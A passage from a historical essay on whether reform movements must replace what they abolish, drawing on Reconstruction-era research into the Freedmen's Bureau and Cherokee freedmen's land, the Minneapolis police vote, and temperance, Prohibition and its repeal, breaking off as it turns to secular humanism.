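The Bureau belonged to the War Department, and army officers filled many of its posts. It distributed millions of food rations, about a third of them to white people, and treated hundreds of thousands of patients. Agents supervised labour contracts, settled disputes between planters and workers, and helped register Black voters. The Bureau also supported thousands of schools, which had nearly 150,000 Black pupils at their peak in 1870.

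The Freedmen's Bureau never had enough staff for its tasks. At its height it had about 900 agents in the former Confederacy, or roughly one for every 4,000 freed people. Chyn and colleagues count 341 counties that had a Bureau office at some point and 543 that never did. Congress cut the Bureau's funding so far that most of its work had stopped by January 1869, and closed it in 1872.

The Bureau's rations and hospitals replaced functions that estates had performed, however badly, while its supervision of contracts and elections enforced freed people's new rights. The schools did neither, because slavery had provided no schooling to replace and slave states had often made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read. People leaving an oppressive practice may need things that the practice never gave them, so a movement that replaces only the old functions could still leave them badly off.

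### Troops, offices and schools

*Was freedom road a dead end?* (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2026) compares about 850 southern counties by how strongly the federal government enforced Reconstruction, the effort from 1865 to 1877 to remake the defeated South. It measures enforcement by whether a county had a Freedmen's Bureau office and how many soldiers could readily reach the county. The comparisons account for each county's location, how well its land suited cotton and the size of its Black population before the war.

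In 1880 about 21 percent of Black children in the average county attended school. Attendance was 4 percentage points higher in counties where the Bureau had opened an office, or 2.4 points higher in a comparison that also accounted for troops and Republican votes. In that second comparison, the share of Black men in better-paid occupations was 2.8 points higher in counties with an office, a large difference given an average of 6.3 percent. Both measures were also higher in counties with more soldiers.

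The pattern was different for land, where Black farmers were more likely to own their farms by 1900 in counties that had had more troops within reach, but a Bureau office made no detectable difference. One would expect this of an agency that had schools to offer but had lost its land. Soldiers could at least protect a buyer's title. An army lieutenant in Florida reported that planters would do everything they could to keep land from freed people, but would probably commit "no overt act" while troops were nearby.

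Frieden and colleagues suggest that the gains lasted because Black voters helped elect Republicans, who raised property taxes and spent the money on schools. Local tax rates in 1870 were about a third higher in counties where Republicans led the vote. Counties where more Black children had attended school in 1870 still had more Black men in better occupations in 1940, long after southern states had taken the vote away from nearly all Black voters.

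The main difficulty, which Frieden and colleagues acknowledge, is that officials did not place troops and offices at random. The Bureau preferred accessible towns with many Black residents, and such towns might have had better prospects anyway. The researchers also conclude that federal help achieved less in cotton counties. Their regressions show worse outcomes there, but they do not directly test whether an extra office or soldier made less difference in those counties.

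Chyn and colleagues accounted for where the Bureau placed its offices by matching each county that had one with similar counties in the same state that had none. They matched counties on six characteristics from around the time of the war, including the size of the enslaved population and access to railways, and then compared election results before and after the Bureau arrived. Results in the two groups had followed similar trends before the war, so the later differences are more likely to have come from the Bureau.

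In the presidential election of 1868, the Republican share of the vote was 5 percentage points higher in Bureau counties. Black voter registration was nearly 14 points higher, and the number of Black officeholders more than doubled. But the Republican advantage shrank as federal oversight weakened, and by the late 1880s it had almost disappeared.

White violence lasted longer than the political gains. Counties with a Bureau office had more lynchings and more attacks on Black schools than comparable counties in the nineteenth century, and almost twice their rate of racial violence in the twentieth. Chyn and colleagues interpret this as a backlash against Black progress. Some of their measures begin only after the Bureau arrived, so they cannot use those measures to check whether the counties were already more violent. Newspapers and officials may also have recorded attacks more fully in places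 with an office. Still, the result held when they controlled for the number of troops, and it appears in several independent sets of records.

The backlash complicates the argument that building a replacement makes a ban easier to keep. The Bureau gave freed people political and economic power at the expense of those who had ruled them, so its opponents had more to fight. Such an institution needs protection for as long as its opponents remain strong, but federal protection ended within a few years.

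The schools did much of their good before that happened. The American Economic Association's *The long-term impacts of Reconstruction-era education* (2025) summarises a study by the economists Daniel Jones and Ethan Schmick, who combined records of roughly 11,000 teachers of freed people with census records that follow individuals over time. They compared Black children in places with many teachers to Black children in places with few, to white children in the same places, and to children whose ages gave them more or fewer years of Reconstruction schooling. Using all three comparisons removes the influence of anything that affected everyone in a district or generation equally.

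Black men who had greater access to schooling as children were 10 percentage points more likely to be literate in 1900. Their occupations also scored 8 percent higher on a measure based on typical income. Many had moved up from farm labourer to tenant farmer, and some had left farming for labouring jobs that paid about 70 percent more. Their sons also had better occupations in 1920. The method cannot fully separate the effect of teachers from that of other help that reached Black children of the same ages in the same places, such as protection by nearby troops. The occupational scores also only approximate what each man earned.

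Opponents burned more than 600 Black schools, and Democrats cut school funding sharply when they regained the southern legislatures. Schooling was still a more durable replacement than the vote, because pupils kept what they had already learned.

### Land in the Cherokee Nation

The best evidence on land comes from the Cherokee Nation, in what is now north-eastern Oklahoma. The Cherokee had held Black people in slavery and joined the Confederacy in 1861. In the peace treaty of 1866, the United States made them accept their former slaves as citizens. Like any other citizen, the freed people could then claim unused public land by fencing and working it, and could sell it or leave it to heirs. The United States imposed no such policy on southern planters.

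Miller compared the gap between Black and non-Black residents of the Cherokee Nation with the gap in the South. Land policy can explain the difference between the two gaps only if the policy did not reflect kinder attitudes among the Cherokee and if freed people in both places started with similar wealth. The evidence supports both conditions fairly well. Cherokee factions had wanted the United States to remove freed people or settle them in a separate area. Before the war, Cherokee law had barred enslaved people from owning any property and free Black people from owning most livestock. The Nation as a whole had $123 worth of livestock per person in 1859, close to the South's $119.

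By 1880 Black household heads in the Cherokee Nation were nearly as likely as others to own a farm. Among male household heads there, 67.8 percent of Black men and 70.4 percent of others owned one, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. In the South, 12.3 percent of Black men and 52.1 percent of white men did, a gap of 39.8 points. The difference between the two, 37.2 points, is Miller's basic estimate of how much access to land narrowed the gap.

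| Black residents | Cherokee Nation | South |
|---|---:|---:|
| Male household heads owning a farm, 1880 | 67.8% | 12.3% |
| Average acres owned per farmer, 1880 | 24.7 | 9.4 |
| Adults whose household head owned the home, 1900 | 77% | 24% |
| Literate adults, 1900 | 54% | 37% |

The table uses the figures from Miller's tables. The text of the same draft gives higher Cherokee figures for 1900, 84 percent for home ownership and 58 percent for literacy, but the gap is wide with either set. Black farmers in the Cherokee Nation owned just over two-thirds as much land as their non-Black neighbours, while those in the South owned 17 percent as much as white farmers. In one comparison, the typical Black farmer's livestock was worth about $190 more in the Cherokee Nation than in the South, and the racial gap in livestock value was about $42 smaller. Part of this advantage disappeared when Miller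 controlled for acreage, as would be expected if land helped farmers buy animals.

The Hoover Institution's *Forty Acres and (No) Mule Reduced Racial Inequality*, a summary of Miller's later work, reports that Black adults in the Cherokee Nation were at first less literate than those in the South but had overtaken them by 1900. Their children were more likely to attend school. Cherokee freed people also planted more fruit trees, which make sense only for a farmer who expects to keep the land. The published version of the study, *The Righteous and Reasonable Ambition to Become a Landholder* (2020), likewise concludes that racial inequality was lower in the Cherokee Nation in both 1880 and 1900.

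These results do not fully isolate the effect of land. A federal general, John Sanborn, helped Cherokee freed people obtain tools and seed and stopped others from driving them off their claims, help that Black settlers under the Southern Homestead Act had lacked. The Cherokee Nation also had plenty of unused land and a smaller proportion of enslaved people than the South, so it had no planter class as strong as the South's. The results for 1900 come from a fairly small group, 789 freed people whom Miller could trace from 1880, together with their families.

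Better treatment in other respects is unlikely to explain the difference. Freed people told a Senate committee in 1885 that the Cherokee denied them the vote, fair juries and decent schools. Their citizenship was still disputed this century. The History News Network reports that a federal court upheld their descendants' treaty rights in 2017 and that the Cherokee Nation's supreme court later did the same. Secure access to land evidently helped freed people a great deal, even though their neighbours did not accept them as equals.

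### How far land could go

Collins and colleagues give reasons not to expect too much from land alone. They linked fathers in the 1880 census to their sons in 1900 and found that about 12 percent of Black fathers owned farms, compared with 44 percent of white fathers. Sons of Black landowners were 11 percentage points more likely to be literate than sons of Black labourers, and 7 points more likely to own a home.

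These advantages were small beside the gap between Black and white families. About 75 percent of sons from the top fifth of Black landowning families could read and write, some 20 points below the rate for sons of landless white farmers. Black landowners' sons were also more likely to work as labourers than the sons of landless white farmers. Black farmers who bought land were probably more skilled or better educated to begin with, so their sons' modest advantages may overstate the effect of owning land.

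The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Miller examined a place where nearly every freed family could claim land, while Collins and colleagues examined families who had acquired it one at a time in a society organised to hold them back. A general land grant might have changed wages, local politics and the power of planters as well as each family's income. Collins and colleagues accept that their data cannot show what such a grant would have done, but they think 40 acres per household would have greatly increased Black wealth, since only 17 percent of Black farmers owned that much in 1880.

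### The gain from ending slavery

Hornbeck and Logan (2025) estimate in *One Giant Leap* that ending slavery, even without providing land to freed people, was worth as much to the American economy as a 4 to 35 percent rise in productivity, or 7 to 60 years of technological progress at the time. Earlier economists had mostly measured what slavery produced, while Hornbeck and Logan also subtract the losses it imposed on enslaved people.

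In their calculation, an enslaver spent about $60 a year on each enslaved person, including food, other upkeep and the yearly cost of the purchase price. The enslaved person bore a much larger cost, which the enslaver did not have to pay. The yearly gain from freeing one person is the enslaved person's cost minus the enslaver's, and the total gain is that amount times four million people. The result depends almost entirely on how one values the cost to the enslaved.

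| Basis for valuing the cost | Yearly cost per person | Gain as a share of 1860 GDP |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay needed to attract free workers to gang labour | $100 | 4% |
| The same, plus control over non-working hours | $180 | 12% |
| Pay that people demand for risking their lives | $420 | 35% |

The first row relies on evidence that planters had to offer freed people about two and a half times the ordinary wage to work in gangs, and that most refused even then. The last row uses studies of the extra pay people want for dangerous jobs, which imply that people value their lives at about 150 times their yearly income, or $6,000 for someone earning $40. At 7 percent interest, that comes to $420 a year.

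Hornbeck and Logan admit that such costs are very hard to measure, as the ninefold range shows. The gain also would not have appeared in ordinary economic statistics, since farm output in the slave states fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880. Their basic model treats work after emancipation as freely chosen, which poorly describes the work of leased convicts or people bound by Black Codes. They consider this later coercion milder than slavery and do not subtract its cost.

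Even the lowest estimate is large, though, and it values only one part of what enslaved people endured. This is a strong reason not to delay a ban until a good replacement is ready, at least when the practice is as harmful as slavery. Hornbeck and Logan also calculate that 40 acres for every freed family would have cost about 15 percent of one year's GDP, equivalent to 1.1 percent of GDP a year at interest. Even the smallest gain they estimate would have covered that cost.

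### Abolition democracy

In *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois used the term "abolition democracy" for the northern political movement to give freed people votes, schools and land, and to use federal power to secure them. Its supporters believed that people could remain free only if they had the means to defend their freedom. Du Bois argued that northern business leaders backed this programme while they needed Black votes against the planters, and abandoned it once they could make peace with the white South. Freed people, he wrote, then "moved back again toward slavery".

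The later statistical work supports much of this account. Political gains faded as federal protection weakened, and land made a large difference where freed people could get it. But the lasting effects of schooling suggest that the retreat was less complete than Du Bois's phrase implies.

Campaigners against prisons and police have revived the idea. The philosopher Angela Davis, in *Abolition Democracy* (2005), argued that the United States had abolished slavery only in a negative sense, because it never built the institutions that would have brought freed people into society as equals. She sees the prison as one result of that failure, and convict leasing as an early link between the two. On this view, a society that wanted to abolish prisons would have to build the schools, health care, housing and ways of dealing with harm that would make prisons unnecessary. The geographer Ruth Wilson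 Gilmore likewise describes abolition as mainly a matter of building. Few other critical movements have adopted the replacement thesis so openly.

A replacement for the police would have to do different work from the institutions Du Bois wanted, which were for the people slavery had harmed, not for the planters. Police forces also harm people, but they answer emergency calls and investigate murders, and many residents of the neighbourhoods they treat worst want someone to do those jobs. Better schools and housing might reduce crime over many years, but they would not help someone during a break-in.

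### The Minneapolis vote

Minneapolis put a version of this idea to voters. In May 2020 a city police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, setting off protests across the country. Two weeks later, nine of the thirteen city council members pledged to begin dismantling the police department. In November 2021 residents voted on a city charter amendment that would have replaced the police department with a Department of Public Safety.

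The amendment promised a "comprehensive public health approach" but left the mayor and council to decide later what the new department would do. The department could employ police officers "if necessary", and the amendment would have removed the charter's minimum number of officers. Voters rejected the amendment by about 56 percent to 44.

Opponents, including Mayor Jacob Frey, complained that the amendment contained no plan, and many voters may have agreed. But on the same day a majority approved a measure allowing the council to introduce rent control, which also left the details for later, so vagueness alone was not enough to defeat a measure. The results may have differed because the rent measure took nothing away at once, whereas the police amendment put at risk a service people already used.

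Other explanations fit the result too. Killings in the city had risen to near their record level of the mid-1990s. In a September poll of likely voters for the *Star Tribune* and other local news organisations, more favoured replacing the department than opposed it, but most did not want fewer officers, and Black voters were especially opposed to cuts. The amendment would also have given the council a share of the mayor's authority over policing, and voters that day approved a separate measure to strengthen the mayor's powers.

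It is impossible to separate these causes using one vote, and a detailed plan might also have lost because it would have given opponents more to attack. Soon afterwards, in December 2021, the city built part of a replacement by sending teams of mental health workers to some emergency calls, while keeping the police department.

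## The temperance movement: coffee houses, soft drinks and Prohibition

Minneapolis voters kept a police department that many of them distrusted, perhaps partly because they had nobody else to call. American temperance campaigners had faced a similar problem with the saloon. By the 1890s some of them accepted that working men went there for more than beer, and they tried to provide the saloon's other attractions without the alcohol. Most of their coffee houses lost money and closed. Soft drink manufacturers, many of whom had no interest in temperance, did far better by selling to people the movement had turned against alcohol. National Prohibition began in 1920 with no settled plan for replacing the saloon, and it was repealed less than fourteen years later.

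### What the saloon provided

Some of the best evidence about saloons comes from reformers who hoped to displace them. In 1893 scholars, clergy and businessmen formed the Committee of Fifty to collect facts about drink that both sides might trust. Melendy (1900), in *The Saloon in Chicago*, reported to one of its subcommittees on all 163 saloons in a working-class ward.

| What the saloon had | Saloons (of 163) |
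|---|---:|
| Tables to sit at | 147 |
| Newspapers | 139 |
| Free lunch | 111 |
| Private stalls | 56 |
| Billiard tables | 44 |
| Business lunch | 24 |
| Music | 8 |

People already called the saloon the working man's club. Each had much the same customers every night, usually men who shared a trade, a nationality or a political party. Some saloonkeepers lent back rooms rent-free to trade unions and musical societies, because the members bought drinks on their way in and out. Employers who needed stonecutters asked at a saloon called the Stonecutters' Exchange. Men out of work could often get a meal or a small loan at a saloon. In large parts of the city, saloons also had the only public toilets, so men who came in just to use them walked past the bar and felt they ought to buy a drink.

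Beer sales paid for the saloons' lunches. Melendy found one saloon that spent $30 to $40 a day on its lunch counter and employed five men to run it. Brewing companies owned many of the saloons, bought food in bulk and competed fiercely for customers. The owner of one restaurant in the business district said he could afford to lose as much as $100 a day to advertise the beer he served. A coffee house would have needed another source of money to match these lunches.

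A replacement for the saloon would also have had to help men without judging them. Melendy believed that saloons fed more people than all of Chicago's charities, without asking whether anyone deserved the food. Men who helped each other find work expected to need the same help later. He warned that the saloon's patron felt bitter towards reformers who wanted to close "the only institution that has befriended him" while offering nothing better.

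Melendy also saw harm in saloons. Prostitutes met customers in the private stalls, though families also sat there on cold nights to save fuel at home. Boys who paid five cents for a game of billiards got a token they could exchange for beer. Saloons illegally sold drink to minors and stayed open all night. His survey covered only one ward. He was looking for functions that a substitute could take over, so he may have given the saloon's social side more weight than a policeman would have. In 1901, Calkins published the committee's full inquiry in *Substitutes for the saloon*. Few of the substitutes the committee encouraged lasted.

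### Public houses without the drink

Many American reformers first recommended beer as a substitute for spirits. The economic historian Stack lists their support among the reasons beer overtook spirits, since some temperance campaigners preferred a weaker drink to rum and whiskey. Immigration from beer-drinking countries and higher wages also helped. A successful replacement can become a target itself, as beer did. Within a few decades, brewers were financing the saloons that the next generation of campaigners wanted to close.

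From the late 1860s, reformers in Britain opened "British Workman" houses, which they advertised as public houses without the drink. In the 1870s, investors formed companies to run coffee taverns on a larger scale. One in Liverpool paid a 10 percent dividend, and one in Leicester was still opening new houses in the 1890s, but many others failed within a few years. Contemporaries blamed weak coffee, dingy rooms, religious tracts on the tables and managers chosen mainly for their piety. Commercial tea-shop chains later took much of the trade in cheap meals without alcohol.

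In the 1880s and early 1890s, Australian investors built dozens of "coffee palaces", alcohol-free hotels that included some of the largest in the country. Many may never have made money. After the depression of the 1890s, some owners turned them into ordinary hotels and others found different uses for the buildings.

Toronto's temperance campaigners had less money to lose. *Battling "the bane of our cities"* (Sendbuehler, 1993) describes the tavern as an important institution for the city's workers, who were at the centre of a fierce debate over local prohibition in 1877. Voters rejected the ban. That year, the local Woman's Christian Temperance Union opened a coffee house on Queen Street West. The coffee house drained the organisation's treasury, and the women had sold it by 1880, according to *The Suppression of Intemperance*, a history of Toronto's coffee houses. A separate committee resolved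 in December 1878 to open two more coffee houses, one near the St Lawrence Market.

The closest imitation of a saloon was probably the Home Salon, which Bishop Samuel Fallows opened in Chicago in 1895. It had a bar and served "Bishop's beer", a non-alcoholic brew of roots and herbs. At first the laboratory that made it worked overtime to meet demand. *A Non-Alcoholic Saloon*, a newspaper report from that April, describes clergymen serving behind the bar. The salon grew out of Fallows's People's Institute, which promoted religion and reform along with recreation.

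About twenty years later, when he was about to try again, Fallows admitted that it had failed. "The workingmen would not patronize my saloon," he told a reporter, although it was in a convenient place and "almost smelled like one". The newspaper item, *Bishop to Start in Saloon Business*, suggests that customers were disappointed because the drink lacked "the punch".

Fallows's experience counts against the view that men went to saloons mainly for company, since they stayed away even though he offered company, a bar and something that looked like beer. But they may have been avoiding the clergymen as much as the root tea, and one failed business cannot show which mattered more. The Liverpool and Leicester companies suggest that men would pay for a place without alcohol if it was well run. However, such places depended on sales of coffee and food, whereas a saloon could give away its food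 and make the money back on beer.

When bans arrived, reformers were still working on an alternative to the bar. Ontario closed its bars in 1916. More than three years later, Clark (1919), in *Coffee Houses as Saloon Substitutes in Toronto*, reported that churches were surveying the city to decide what kind of social centre each district needed. Pool rooms, bowling alleys and cinemas had already taken many of the bars' customers. Clark thought that married men were enjoying more time with their families but that young single men were wandering around downtown with nowhere to go. Clark's newspaper supported prohibition, which makes the admission about single men more credible.

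In New York, Theodore Roosevelt's sons opened a coffee house in a former barroom on West 44th Street in 1919. They wanted it to cover its costs without making a profit, and they let customers sit for as long as they liked. The family sold the business in 1928. GG Archives' *From Saloon to Sanctuary* reprints a January 1921 article from a coffee merchants' magazine about a men's coffee house in New York. The article said the city could not have enough good ones. Given the magazine's readers, this was partly wishful thinking, but a few coffee houses could not have replaced the thousands of saloons the city once had.

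### Breweries and soft drinks

Soft drinks replaced alcohol on a far larger scale than coffee houses ever did, and the temperance movement helped create demand for them. *From Pabst to Pepsi* (Hiatt, Sine and Tolbert, 2009) studies how the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) affected American breweries and soft drink producers between 1870 and 1920. The WCTU was the leading temperance organisation for most of that period. Its membership rose from about 27,000 in 1879 to 168,000 in 1900 and 346,000 in 1921 (Fordham University, *WCTU growth*).

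The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) campaigned to make drinking less respectable, taught the public and schoolchildren about the dangers of alcohol, and lobbied for laws against it. Hiatt and colleagues used statistical models to study the effects of this work. They concluded that it contributed to brewery failures and that the changes it brought about in attitudes and law also encouraged new soft drink firms.

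Hiatt and his colleagues identified three ways the temperance movement helped soft drink makers. People who no longer wanted to serve alcohol on social occasions needed something else to offer guests. The movement's ideals also gave some founders a reason to go into business, and failing breweries left behind equipment and buildings that others could use. Hiatt said on the University of Colorado podcast Creative Distillation (*Transcript for Episode 40*, 2023) that some soft drink makers bought old brewery plants cheaply and converted them.

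Some founders shared the WCTU's beliefs. Hiatt gives the example of Charles Hires, a teetotaller who wanted to wean Pennsylvania coal miners off beer. Hires planned to call his drink "root tea" until somebody pointed out that miners were more likely to buy "root beer". Other founders were pharmacists who saw a chance to sell their tonics to a wider public. Tolbert, David and Sine (2011), in *Studying Choice and Change*, cite Asa Candler, the founder of the Coca-Cola Company, who marketed his product as a "temperance drink" in response to the new demand.

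A movement can therefore create a market for replacements that others supply, well before it wins a national ban. The WCTU did not intend this result, and Hiatt doubts that its members would have encouraged the soft drink industry if they had known how fond children would become of sugary drinks.

The study does not show how large the soft drink industry would have been without the movement. Sugar had become cheaper, bottling had improved and more people lived in cities, all of which would have helped sellers of sweet drinks anyway. Places with many WCTU members may also have differed in other ways that made them poor markets for beer. It is still plausible that the movement helped the industry, because soft drink makers used the language of temperance in their advertising.

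Some breweries began to supply the replacement for alcohol. Hernandez (2015) found that breweries which lost customers to local bans bought machinery for making soft drinks. This made it cheaper to switch when national Prohibition arrived and helped them survive. Because local bans spread gradually, at least some of the movement's opponents had time to find another source of income, whereas a sudden national ban would have caught more of them unprepared.

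Soft drinks replaced only part of what the saloon had offered. A bottle of root beer gave people something to hold at a party, but saloons had also cashed cheques and provided toilets, a heated room and a free lunch. Chicago's expensive saloons already stocked soft drinks in 1900 and priced them high. One manager told Melendy that "we are not here to sell soft drinks", since alcohol was more profitable. Companies competed to supply drinks, which people would pay for by the bottle, and left the other services to whoever was willing to lose money on them.

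### A single demand

The Anti-Saloon League did more than any other organisation to win national Prohibition, and it offered no substitute for the saloon. Ohio campaigners founded the League in 1893, and it became a national body two years later. It raised money through Protestant churches and used the money to influence elections. The League asked politicians only about alcohol, while the WCTU also worked for women's suffrage, prison reform and better conditions for workers. The League supported candidates of either party who would vote for its bills, including some who drank.

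This method worked because neither party could count on winning close elections without the League's voters. The League first sought laws that let towns and counties vote to close their saloons, then moved on to whole states. Local campaigns let it avoid arguing about the final goal, because people who would not have supported a national ban might still vote to close the bar on their own street. In 1913 it began campaigning for a constitutional amendment. By the end of 1916 roughly half the states had their own prohibition laws. Congress approved the amendment in December 1917, and the states ratified it in January 1919. The League's success fits Gamson's finding that groups with a single demand did better.

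Events also helped the League. The federal income tax, introduced in 1913, made the government less dependent on liquor taxes, which had supplied about 30 percent of federal revenue in 1910. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, campaigners could argue that brewing wasted grain, and many leading brewers had German names. These events may help to explain a puzzle that Schrad (2007) points out. Prohibition came when Americans were drinking less than in the nineteenth century and temperance organisations had fewer members than at their peak, although the WCTU, at least, was still growing.

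The League's single demand left open which drinks would be banned. The Eighteenth Amendment banned the manufacture, transport and sale of "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. Some of its supporters had expected light beer and wine to remain legal. Congress then passed the Volstead Act of 1919, which banned almost any drink with more than 0.5 percent alcohol. Voters had often understood the reform as closing saloons, but it now also covered a glass of beer at dinner.

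### How far drinking fell

Nobody kept sales figures for illegal drink, so historians have to estimate consumption during Prohibition from its effects. In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used records of deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. From how these measures had moved with consumption when drinking was legal, they estimated that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its pre-Prohibition level at first, then rose to 60 or 70 percent within several years.

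The method has weaknesses. Police may have changed how often they arrested drunks, and poisonous bootleg liquor could have killed people who were drinking no more than before. Cirrhosis also takes years to develop. But the historian Kerr reaches a similar broad result, putting drinking in the early 1920s at about 30 percent of its former level, followed by some increase. Contrary to its popular reputation, Prohibition reduced drinking substantially, though less so as time went on.

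Researchers disagree about how long the reduction lasted. According to Kerr, drinking took a long time to return to its old level after repeal, whereas Miron and Zwiebel thought it was close to that level within about a decade. The answer also depends on the baseline, because state bans and wartime restrictions had already reduced drinking before 1920.

The effect on welfare is even less certain. The movement spoke above all for women and children who suffered when men drank, and less drinking probably meant less violence at home and more money for food. In a later study, Miron and Angela Dills estimated that Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis by 10 to 20 percent. But illegal liquor blinded or killed some drinkers, gangs fought over the trade, and brewery workers and bartenders lost their jobs. According to *The Brew Deal*, a history of the industry's revival, nearly 90 percent of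 American breweries were gone by 1932.

### Why repeal came

Americans had at least four reasons to turn against Prohibition. They had lost the saloon as a place to meet, the government could not enforce the law, the ban covered beer and wine as well as spirits, and after 1929 the country badly needed jobs and tax revenue. All four probably contributed, but they differ in how well they explain why support lasted through the 1920s and then collapsed.

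Missing the saloon does not seem to be why men wanted Prohibition to end. If it were, their discontent should have been greatest soon after the saloons closed, but voters kept electing Congresses with large dry majorities, including in 1928. By the early 1930s people also had other places to go. Illegal bars, or speakeasies, had replaced some saloons, and the cinema, the radio and the car had changed how people spent their evenings. The strongest evidence is that even opponents of Prohibition promised not to bring the saloon back. When Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed repeal in December 1933, he asked the states not to permit its return "either in its old form or in some modern guise".

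Poor enforcement does not explain the timing of repeal much better, because it was a problem from the beginning. The federal government started with about 1,500 agents and expected the states to do much of the work. New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923. An official commission reported in 1931 that enforcement was failing, but advised against repeal. Bootlegging and gang violence gave repeal campaigners powerful arguments, though voters had put up with both for years.

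The breadth of the law better explains why Prohibition lost support. In 1922 the *Literary Digest*, a magazine, ran a large postal poll asking readers and others whether they wanted to enforce the law, relax it to allow light wine and beer, or repeal it. About 41 percent chose to relax it, 39 percent chose enforcement and 21 percent chose repeal. Ten years later, nearly three-quarters of respondents to another *Digest* poll wanted repeal. Respondents were not a representative sample, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they suggest that a ban on spirits alone would have had more support in the early years. The Anti-Saloon League resisted any change that would allow beer, so people who merely wanted a beer had no one to vote for except those who wanted to end the ban altogether.

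The Depression best explains why repeal came when it did. Income tax revenue fell by more than half between 1930 and 1933, and legal alcohol offered a new source of taxes and jobs. *The Brew Deal* recounts that Roosevelt asked Congress in March 1933 to legalise weak beer so that breweries could hire again. The beer went on sale in April. The states ratified the Twenty-first Amendment, which repealed the Eighteenth, on 5 December. By 1936, alcohol taxes supplied about 13 percent of federal revenue.

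Failing to replace the money a practice provides thus matters more than failing to replace the company it provides. The liquor trade had provided revenue for governments and wages for a great many people. The income tax replaced the revenue, and Prohibition probably could not have passed without it, but it failed as a substitute when incomes collapsed. Nobody had replaced the lost jobs. Laid-off brewery workers could look for work in other industries while those were hiring, but by 1933 about a quarter of the workforce was unemployed.

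Experience abroad suggests that the Depression was not the only thing that could make these costs intolerable. Schrad counts ten countries that adopted some form of prohibition in this period and argues that theories of why it was adopted do not explain why it was repealed. The Soviet government returned to selling vodka in 1925, largely because it needed the revenue. Norway gave up its ban on spirits in 1927, after wine-exporting countries had threatened to stop buying Norwegian fish. Both bans ended before the Depression began, after lost income had made them expensive to keep.

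### Selling drink without the profit

Swedish towns kept the drink trade but removed the reason to expand it. In 1865 Gothenburg began to transfer its licences for selling spirits to a single company. The company's shareholders could earn only a modest fixed return, and the remaining profit went to public bodies, mainly the town. Its bar managers earned nothing extra by selling spirits, but they could make money on food and coffee. They had to keep the premises clean and could not sell spirits on credit.

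Under this arrangement, a manager in Gothenburg did better if customers ate more and drank less, whereas the saloonkeepers Melendy later saw in Chicago gave away food to sell beer. Other Swedish towns adopted the system, and Norwegian towns developed their own version in the 1870s, in which more of the surplus went to charities and local improvements. Several American reformers admired the system. Elgin Gould, who wrote a report on it for the US government in 1893, later served on the Committee of Fifty's subcommittee on substitutes.

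The company's sales of spirits per person in Gothenburg fell from the mid-1870s, but the company did not control beer, and people drank more of it. Taking the trade away from private owners also did not remove the profit motive, because towns came to rely on the income, which gave councillors a reason to keep the bars open. Norway's version was partly an attempt to avoid this. South Carolina had worse trouble with its state monopoly on liquor sales, which it set up in 1893 and abolished in 1907 after repeated corruption scandals.

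Sweden later made its controls stricter. From 1914 Ivan Bratt, a Stockholm doctor, introduced ration books that limited how much spirits each customer could buy, and the system soon covered the country. In 1922 Swedish voters rejected full prohibition by 51 percent to 49. Rationing lasted until 1955, and a state company still runs the shops that sell wine and spirits. Sweden kept strong limits on drink for much longer than the United States kept its ban. Sweden's smaller population and more centralised government, among other differences, may help explain this. But the state and moderate drinkers also had less reason to want the Swedish system gone, because it preserved the state's revenue and still let people buy alcohol.

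Britain tried something similar during the First World War, when the government was worried about drunkenness among munitions workers. In 1916 it began to take over pubs and breweries around Carlisle and Gretna, near the English-Scottish border. The Gretna Tavern, which opened that year, had a new kind of layout and offered food and recreation. Unlike the Home Salon, it also sold beer. The government ran pubs in the area until the 1970s.

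### What replaced Prohibition

Repeal returned most decisions about alcohol to the states. A few stayed dry, the last of them, Mississippi, until 1966. More than a dozen ran the wholesale trade or the liquor shops themselves, while the rest licensed private sellers. Many states let towns and counties vote to remain dry, which restored the local choice that existed before the national ban.

Most states also passed rules to prevent brewers from controlling bars as they had before 1920, under an arrangement that had paid for the saloon's attractions. Alcohol producers generally had to sell through independent wholesalers, and could not own bars or give them equipment or money in return for stocking their brands. Some states banned free lunches. *Brewing Success in a Drought*, a history of how breweries survived Prohibition, says the industry that emerged "bore little resemblance to the old system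 of brewery-owned saloons".

By this measure the Anti-Saloon League achieved the aim in its name. The brewery-owned saloon disappeared and did not return, even after Prohibition ended. Regulation kept it away, with some help from cinemas and from refrigerators, which made it easier to drink beer at home. This is evidence against the claim that a practice will come back unless something takes over all its functions. The League had failed to distinguish the saloon, which it could get rid of, from the drink that many people still wanted.

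The saloon had also provided company, which neither the law nor the market replaced for people who could not drink safely. In 1935 Bill Wilson, a stockbroker, and Robert Smith, a surgeon, founded Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) in Akron, Ohio. AA members meet regularly to talk about their drinking and help each other stop, as the men in the saloons Melendy described helped each other find work. Members pay for the room and the coffee, and AA refuses money from outsiders, so nobody has to feel that they are accepting charity.

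Alcoholics Anonymous (AA) took no position on whether alcohol should be legal, and it served a much smaller group than the saloon had. It seems to work for that group. In a 2020 review of 27 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that evaluates medical evidence, John Kelly and colleagues found that programmes designed to bring people into AA led to more continuous abstinence than other established treatments. AA has also lasted far longer than the coffee houses, perhaps because it never had to compete with the saloon for people who still wanted to drink.

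## Secular humanism: congregations and ceremonies without religion

Men who gave up the saloon lost a place to meet, and people who leave a church may lose much more. A church offers its members an account of why they exist and what happens when they die. It also teaches them how to behave, marks births, marriages and deaths, gives them company every week, and raises money for people in need. A movement that wants to replace churches can take on one of these functions and leave the rest.

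Secular humanism is the view that people can live good and meaningful lives without gods or an afterlife. Humanists UK, in *How humanist are you?* (2014), defines humanists as non-religious people who look to "science, reason, empathy, and compassion" to live ethically. Many people fit that definition without knowing it, but far fewer join humanist organisations. These organisations have campaigned against state churches, blasphemy laws and compulsory prayer in schools, and their opposition to religious authority makes organised humanism a critical movement.

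### A critique or a way of life

Non-believers in the nineteenth century were already arguing about what to offer in place of religion. George Holyoake, the British newspaper editor who coined the word "secularism" in 1851, wanted a practical ethics for this life that people could adopt whatever they thought about God. Charles Bradlaugh, who founded the National Secular Society in 1866, thought secularists had to attack Christianity directly.

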